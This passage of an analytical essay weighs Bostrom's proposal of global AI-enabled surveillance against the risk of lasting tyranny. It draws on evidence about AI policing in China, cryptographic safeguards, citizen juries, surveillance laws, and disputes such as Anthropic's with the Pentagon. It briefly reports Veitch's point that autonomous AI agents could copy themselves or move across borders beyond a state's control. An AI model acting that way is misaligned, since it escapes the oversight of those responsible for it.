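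AI could also reduce a ruler's dependence on other people. A secret police force needs informers, clerks to read their reports and officers to make arrests, and any of them may leak, take bribes or refuse an order. In another note, Bostrom observes that a leader who killed much of the population today would usually spark revolts and crash the economy. He imagines these deterrents weakening if a centralized AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace workers. He adds that the motive for mass killing would probably weaken too, since such a ruler could stay in power without it. Such a regime might kill fewer people than Stalin's did and be much harder to end.

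The legal scholar Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Such states control people through threats and loyalty, but an AI agent cannot go to prison and only simulates loyalty to the party. It can copy itself or move across borders, and outsiders can hack the systems the state depends on. Automation may also leave many citizens unemployed and angry.

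These are real problems for a dictator, but Veitch offers no data for the argument, and it applies best to agents that act on their own. A program that classifies video can serve a dictator without being loyal, as long as it works. A ruler's insecurity also would not necessarily make the population freer, since citizens would still be living under the AI police if hackers or a rival faction took it over.

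The best evidence on whether AI helps a government keep control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported between 2014 and 2020 with local government contracts for facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases by its public security agencies rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. To test whether the unrest caused the purchases, the researchers used only the part of the unrest that local weather predicted, and the estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

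They also tested whether the technology worked. Weather that tends to increase protests had less effect in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce the effect. Security agencies that bought more AI later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, which fits Bostrom's worry about replacing people.

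Beraja and colleagues studied local unrest, and their results are good evidence that AI helps suppress protest. The results are weak evidence that AI makes a regime permanent because, if Caplan is right, local unrest was never what brought totalitarian regimes down. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

### Remedies that do more harm than the hazard

Some critics think Bostrom's approach underrates this danger. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn of response risk, the possibility that a remedy does more harm than the hazard. In *Democratising Risk*, they ask researchers who study human extinction to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and to make the field's judgements more democratic. This is a fair demand here because the case for the Panopticon rests on guesses about how many people want to destroy civilization and how easy that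 will become.

Caplan made a similar objection eleven years before Bostrom's article. He observed that totalitarian movements begin by insisting that the world faces a terrible evil that justifies any sacrifice, and he feared that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the rationale for world government. He accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action, but he thought people had made this kind of claim too often.

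He also gives a reason to doubt that a captured system would keep doing its original job. People in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Such regimes can be very effective against a danger they take seriously, as Stalin's rapid nuclear programme showed. But a tyrant might well move the best officers and software from watching bomb-makers to watching dissidents, which would leave the world under a tyranny and with little of the protection the system was meant to provide.

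Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry ask who gets to speak for humanity. Everybody has an interest in survival, but somebody has to decide which threats count and what people should give up to be safe from them, and most of humanity is unlikely to have a say in those decisions. Ćirković defends Bostrom against them, and there is a reasonable case for doing so, because a danger can be real no matter who points it out, and Bostrom describes what would stabilize a vulnerable world without claiming the authority to order it. But who speaks for humanity matters a great deal once a government proposes to build a surveillance system. Bostrom concedes that people might see a global institution as less legitimate than their own state, and that it might gradually stop serving the public interest.

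### A simple test

Bostrom's last reply to the turnkey problem is that the protection might be worth some extra risk of totalitarianism. A simple inequality makes the trade explicit. Building the system is worthwhile only if

chance of devastation × share prevented × badness of devastation > added chance of lasting tyranny × badness of lasting tyranny

Suppose the system would cut the chance of devastation from 10 to 5 per cent but raise the chance of lasting tyranny by 4 percentage points. It would then be worth building only if lasting tyranny is less than 1.25 times as bad as devastation.

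The 4 percentage points are less pessimistic than they may look. A half per cent chance of seizure each year comes to about 20 per cent over 45 years, and if one seizure in five led to lasting tyranny, the chance of lasting tyranny would be 4 per cent. The test is also biased in the system's favour because it leaves out the financial cost, the everyday loss of privacy, and the harm done by any tyranny that eventually falls. By Caplan's count, totalitarian and similarly brutal governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and most of those governments eventually fell.

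A system that requires a single world government does worse on his own estimates. He puts the risk of lasting tyranny at 5 per cent overall and 25 per cent for a world with one country, an increase of 20 points. If the system cuts the risk of devastation by 5 points, it is worth having only if lasting tyranny is less than a quarter as bad as devastation. But his figures cover a thousand years, and the chance of devastation over so long a period could be far above 10 per cent. If it were 50 per cent, and the system still prevented half, the system would again break even if lasting tyranny were 1.25 times as bad as devastation.

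The choice of what counts as "devastation" matters even more than these numbers. The VWH's threshold is well short of extinction, and civilization could recover from a disaster that only just met it. Bostrom told UnHerd that many collapses might not be existential catastrophes, because another civilization could rise hundreds or thousands of years later. He also said that a global surveillance dystopia would count as one if it were bad enough and nobody could ever overthrow it. So the inequality may compare a recoverable disaster with a permanent one. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is a hundred times as bad as devastation should accept an added risk of tyranny of no more than 1 in 2,000 in return for those 5 points of reduced devastation risk.

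A fair comparison has to include the black balls that would kill everyone. If extinction makes up 1 of the 10 points, the system prevents half a point of extinction and adds 4 points of tyranny. Counting only those outcomes, building it makes sense if permanent tyranny is less than an eighth as bad as extinction. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. But a tyranny that falls after a thousand years is not permanent, and anyone willing to wait that long for civilization to recover from a collapse should be willing to wait as long for a dictatorship to fall.

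### Whether an early project would pre-empt a worse one

Bostrom hopes that a careful early project would pre-empt a reckless one. If the early project lowered the total chance of lasting tyranny, the right-hand side of the inequality would be negative. The system would then pass the test however bad tyranny is, and most of this arithmetic would be unnecessary.

Suppose that without an early project there is a 20 per cent chance of a crash programme, and that 30 per cent of crash programmes end in lasting tyranny. The risk of lasting tyranny is then 6 per cent. An early project with a 4 per cent risk of its own would lower the total if it made every crash programme unnecessary. If it prevented only half of them, the total would rise to about 7 per cent. It would have to prevent about two-thirds to break even.

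The early project starts at a disadvantage because its risk begins as soon as somebody builds it, whereas the crisis may never come. To be worthwhile, it also has to replace the crash programme. Frightened leaders who already had a half-used Panopticon might remove its limits, and the careful project would then have saved them several years of work on building an unrestricted one.

The six systems that Sania and colleagues studied offer a little evidence about whether surveillance systems introduced in calm times are less likely to be abused. A security crisis preceded at least three of them, including the policing platform China uses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Officials justified all but two of the six mainly on grounds of public safety. Of those two, Amsterdam dismantled SlimmeCheck, and Moscow's police used Sfera against protesters. A system introduced in calm times can evidently still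 be abused, but two cases are far too few to show how much a calm start helps.

An early project could also encourage other governments to build worse ones. Bostrom admits in a note that even a system that worked as intended might inspire others without the same democratic safeguards. Trade could have a similar effect. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a security contract in a place with recent unrest. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home, and that these imports coincide with a broader decline in their institutions. The imports may not have caused the decline. But a government that paid to develop the Panopticon would also be creating companies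 with a reason to sell it abroad. Any tyranny their customers built would also belong on the right-hand side of the inequality.

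## Judging whether safeguards would hold

The risk of tyranny would be lower if designers could make the system hard to misuse. Bostrom proposes doing this through structured transparency, so that nobody can operate the system alone or learn more than they need. He thinks there might be "no fundamental barrier" to a system that does its official job very well and is also "somewhat resistant" to other uses. He leaves open how likely this is in practice.

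### How structured transparency works

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines structured transparency as enforcing preset rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and how they may use it. A secret ballot is an old example, since the public learns the total but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

Limiting surveillance recordings to their intended use is difficult for three reasons. Once somebody has a copy of a recording, no technical barrier stops them using it for something else. Recordings also mix useful facts with irrelevant ones, so a video that shows whether a suspect was in a room also shows everything else that happened there. Finally, an overseer can control who watches the video, but the overseer then needs supervision too.

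Ben Garfinkel, who co-wrote the paper, used the example of a bomb-sniffing dog in a 2018 talk. A police officer who opens a bag sees everything in it. If a dog that barks only at explosives sniffs the bag instead, the officer learns only whether it contains explosives, and the bag's owner can hear whether the dog barked.

Cryptography can do something similar with data. In 2010, a group robbed banks in three cities in Arizona and Colorado, and the FBI looked for phones that had connected to towers near all the robberies. According to Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, the search gave the FBI the records of 149,999 people. Researchers later designed a way to run the same search without handing over the records:

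1. The phone company encrypts its list of the phones that used each tower.
2. The FBI encrypts its query, so the company does not learn whom or what it is looking for.
3. Software compares the lists while they are still encrypted.
4. The FBI receives only the numbers that appear on every list.

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, they might work like this:

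- **Input privacy:** software analyses the recording from a freedom tag without any person being able to watch it.
- **Output privacy:** an officer who gets an alert can't work out from it what else the wearer was doing.
- **Input verification:** a digital signature shows that the recording came from a real tag and that nobody has altered it.
- **Output verification:** an outside auditor can check that the approved software ran correctly, without seeing the recordings.
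- **Flow governance:** several parties each hold part of a key, so none of them can unlock a recording or change the rules alone.

Computing on encrypted data is slow or needs a lot of communication, so doing it with continuous video from eight billion tags would be very demanding. The tags could instead analyse the video themselves and send only alerts, but then whoever controlled the software updates could change what the tags sent.

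### What cryptography cannot guarantee

If the designers and programmers make no mistakes, cryptography can guarantee that a recording stays locked unless enough key-holders agree to open it. Garfinkel also describes a method, which he traces to a 2016 paper by Joshua Kroll, for proving to the public that an agency is still following an approved procedure without publishing the procedure. Both safeguards have advantages over trusting officials, but the designers still have to decide how many key-holders must agree, and every choice has drawbacks.

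Suppose all five key-holders must agree to unlock a recording. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five are corrupt is 1 in 100,000. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing or answering too late, the police will fail to unlock 23 per cent of the recordings of real plotters. Requiring only three of the five to agree reduces that to about 0.1 per cent, or one plotter in 860, but the chance that at least three key-holders are corrupt rises to nearly 1 per cent. Where a single attack is enough to devastate civilization, the system would have to miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000.

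The calculation also assumes that the key-holders act independently, but a government can pass a law ordering all of them to comply at once. Even a 1 per cent chance of such a law would be a thousand times the chance of five key-holders being corrupted separately. Key-holders in other countries would be harder to coerce, but few governments would let foreigners veto their police.

Several of the schemes in Monteiro's survey have this weakness. In one, custodians such as courts and universities must jointly request access to a phone, and randomly chosen citizens must then approve the request. Its designers admit that it fails if the police secretly coerce all the custodians or routinely silence the citizens. Another scheme allows the police to decrypt a message only after a judge approves the request and a notice appears in a public ledger. A dishonest judge and dishonest police could still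 abuse this scheme, although the abuse would leave a trace in the ledger.

A state can deprive people of encryption that works by putting legal pressure on the company that supplies it, as happened in Britain. Monteiro reports that British officials ordered Apple to disable an optional feature that encrypts customers' cloud data so that Apple cannot read it. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain and challenged the order, and the government tried and failed to keep the challenge secret. News reports suggested that Britain had dropped the order after senior American officials intervened, but later reports described a second order covering only British citizens' data.

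Bostrom lists other ways a well-intentioned system could fail. People could subvert it while building it, or it could have bugs or institutional flaws that show up only after a period of normal use. Cryptographers know the second problem well. When Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, proposed a way for the police to unlock phones, the researcher Eran Tromer saw at once how a criminal could trick the police into unlocking someone else's phone. A standby system would be especially prone to hidden flaws because it would get little normal use before the emergency. Good cryptography at home also would not stop other states from copying the surveillance without the safeguards.

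Monteiro reports that researchers with a range of views agree that no current scheme for giving the police access to phones is ready for the billions in use. His main objection is that even a perfectly secure scheme would impose the machinery of surveillance on everybody, including people under no suspicion. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools are morally neutral and that one must always ask whom an information flow is ideal for.

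### The citizen jury

Bostrom's citizen jury would stop officers from acting on their own suspicions, since an anonymized clip would need ten votes out of 100 to reach the authorities.

The table shows how often a clip would go forward if each juror votes independently, first under Bostrom's rule and then under a stricter one.

| Chance that each juror votes yes | Forwarded if 10 votes are enough | Forwarded if it takes 20 votes |
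|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 3 per cent | Almost never |
| 10 per cent | 55 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 99.8 per cent | 54 per cent |
| 30 per cent | Almost always | 99 per cent |

If each juror wrongly votes yes on 5 per cent of innocent clips, the authorities see about 3 per cent of those clips. If each juror wrongly votes yes on 10 per cent of innocent clips of a minority, the authorities see about 55 per cent of them. A mild prejudice that only doubles each juror's error rate therefore makes an innocent member of the minority nearly twenty times as likely to face investigation. Choosing jurors at random does not help when many people share the prejudice. Anonymizing the clip helps only partly, because a voice, clothes or a prayer may still reveal a person's identity or group.

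The stricter rule protects the minority much better, but it misses more real plots. If 30 per cent of jurors recognise a real plot, Bostrom's rule would miss fewer than one such plot in two million, while the stricter rule would miss about one in 110. The share of jurors who recognise a plot might be much lower for an unfamiliar weapon, since the authorities could hardly explain to random citizens how to make it.

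Serving on the jury would also be a lot of work. If the software flagged each person once a year, everybody would have to watch 100 clips a year on average. And the jury could judge only the clips it received, so a government that wanted to watch its opponents could send their recordings straight to the police.

### Limiting what the system looks for

Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. This limit is too weak, because large majorities have often condemned harmless behaviour, such as homosexuality or leaving the dominant religion. A better rule would also require that the act could kill a very large number of people.

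Enforcing a rule about what surveillance may look for is the harder problem. A camera that can record someone assembling a bomb can also record them printing leaflets, and the operator only has to change what the software looks for. Apple's 2021 plan to scan customers' photos for known images of child abuse had a similar weakness. The phone would have compared photos with a list, and Apple would have acted only after about 30 matches. But the method could have found any image added to the list, and Apple kept the power to change the threshold. Apple later abandoned the plan.

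Publishing the list of forbidden acts would let the public check it, but for a black ball technology the list might show people how to use it. Kroll's method could in principle prove that the secret rules had certain formal properties, though it is hard to see how anyone would write "this looks for weapons and not for dissent" as a formal property of a program that interprets video.

If a proposal concerns a known danger, the safest way to limit its scope is to use sensors that can't detect much else. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can't read letters, and a radiation detector can't recognise a protester. A standby system can't be limited this way, because Bostrom wants it ready before anyone knows what the danger is, so it needs sensors that can detect almost anything.

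### Laws

In 2012, EFF described two ways the NSA could weaken legal limits. Former NSA official William Binney said the agency could have limited itself to international communications by tapping cables where they reach the coast, but instead tapped inland switching centres, which also carried most domestic traffic. Defence Department rules also counted electronic data as "collected" only once somebody had processed it into intelligible form. Under a similar definition, a government could store everyone's tag recordings for years and say it had not collected them.

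Binney also suggested an automated warrant system to bring the surveillance back within the Constitution. The Blaze's *New Details on NSA's 'Spy Center'*, which summarized his interview with *Wired*, reported that the idea was not adopted, though he had hoped for reform under President Obama. If his account is right, the agency was offered a safer design and was free to reject it. Faster warrants would have protected people only if judges still examined them properly.

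Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows what happens when a surveillance power expires. It lets US agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. The people affected have very few ways of finding out, as EFF's Josh Richman wrote on Techdirt in June 2026.

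Congress had to renew Section 702 periodically, which is a safeguard because the surveillance should end if Congress does nothing. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Congress failed to act in time, and the authority lapsed on 12 June. But collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that a special court approves the surveillance a year at a time, and that the law lets collection continue until the current approval runs out. The court had last approved it in March.

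In November, the intelligence chiefs and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters wanted to extend it through the annual defence bill, although the new Democratic majority would probably reform it. On 18 November it was still unclear whether they would succeed. The expiry date forced a valuable public argument, but it did not work as an off switch. Buterin's proposed AI chips would have a much faster off switch because they would need fresh approval every week.

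American agencies can also avoid some limits by buying data. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone-location history from a phone company. Agencies have since bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. An agency can start buying data as soon as it has the money, and the people whose data it buys would not normally know.

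The European Union's AI Act has a stricter rule. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A country must pass its own law to use the exceptions. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use first, but in an emergency police can start at once and request approval within 24 hours. Police must also notify regulators of each use, so somebody outside the force should notice if such use becomes routine.

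Repealing the ban would take new EU legislation, which is slow. A government could get around it much faster, because the Act does not cover systems that governments use only for national security. The ban also restricts identifying people, whereas a freedom tag would mainly classify what they are doing. The ban is useful against the kind of system that Moscow used on protesters, but it would not necessarily stop a Panopticon.

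### Contracts

A company can also refuse to let a government use its technology for surveillance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The difference matters because much surveillance is lawful, including some analysis of purchased data.

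After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a national security supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two laws. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights and that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, while Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations.

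The courts disagreed. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and cited the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision.

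Although there is a fair argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how to use lawful powers, the ruling is bad for structured transparency, which depends on parties who can refuse. The court accepted that the government could treat a supplier's refusal as a security risk. The designation came eight months after the contract, and Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars. The public noticed because Anthropic refused openly, and might not notice if a supplier quietly agreed to drop its limits.

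Dividing control between several organizations can weaken oversight. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented AI systems can escape it because responsibility is spread among so many parties. If a company, a ministry and a police force each hold part of a key, each might assume that the others are checking. The researchers also found that human oversight fails when the people using a system do not follow its rules.

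### Chat scanning

AI companies already run something that resembles Bostrom's sketch on a smaller scale. OpenAI said in 2025 that its software looks for ChatGPT users who are planning to harm others and sends their conversations to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers can ban the user, and if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police.

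In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over its violent content but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI then loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

That was an understandable response, and earlier contact might have helped. But it shows that a disaster creates pressure to report more users, because the public hears about the killer whom the reviewers didn't report and hardly ever about the innocent people whose conversations they read. OpenAI can change its threshold without asking a legislature or a court, and outsiders have little way of measuring how many more innocent users it reports as a result.
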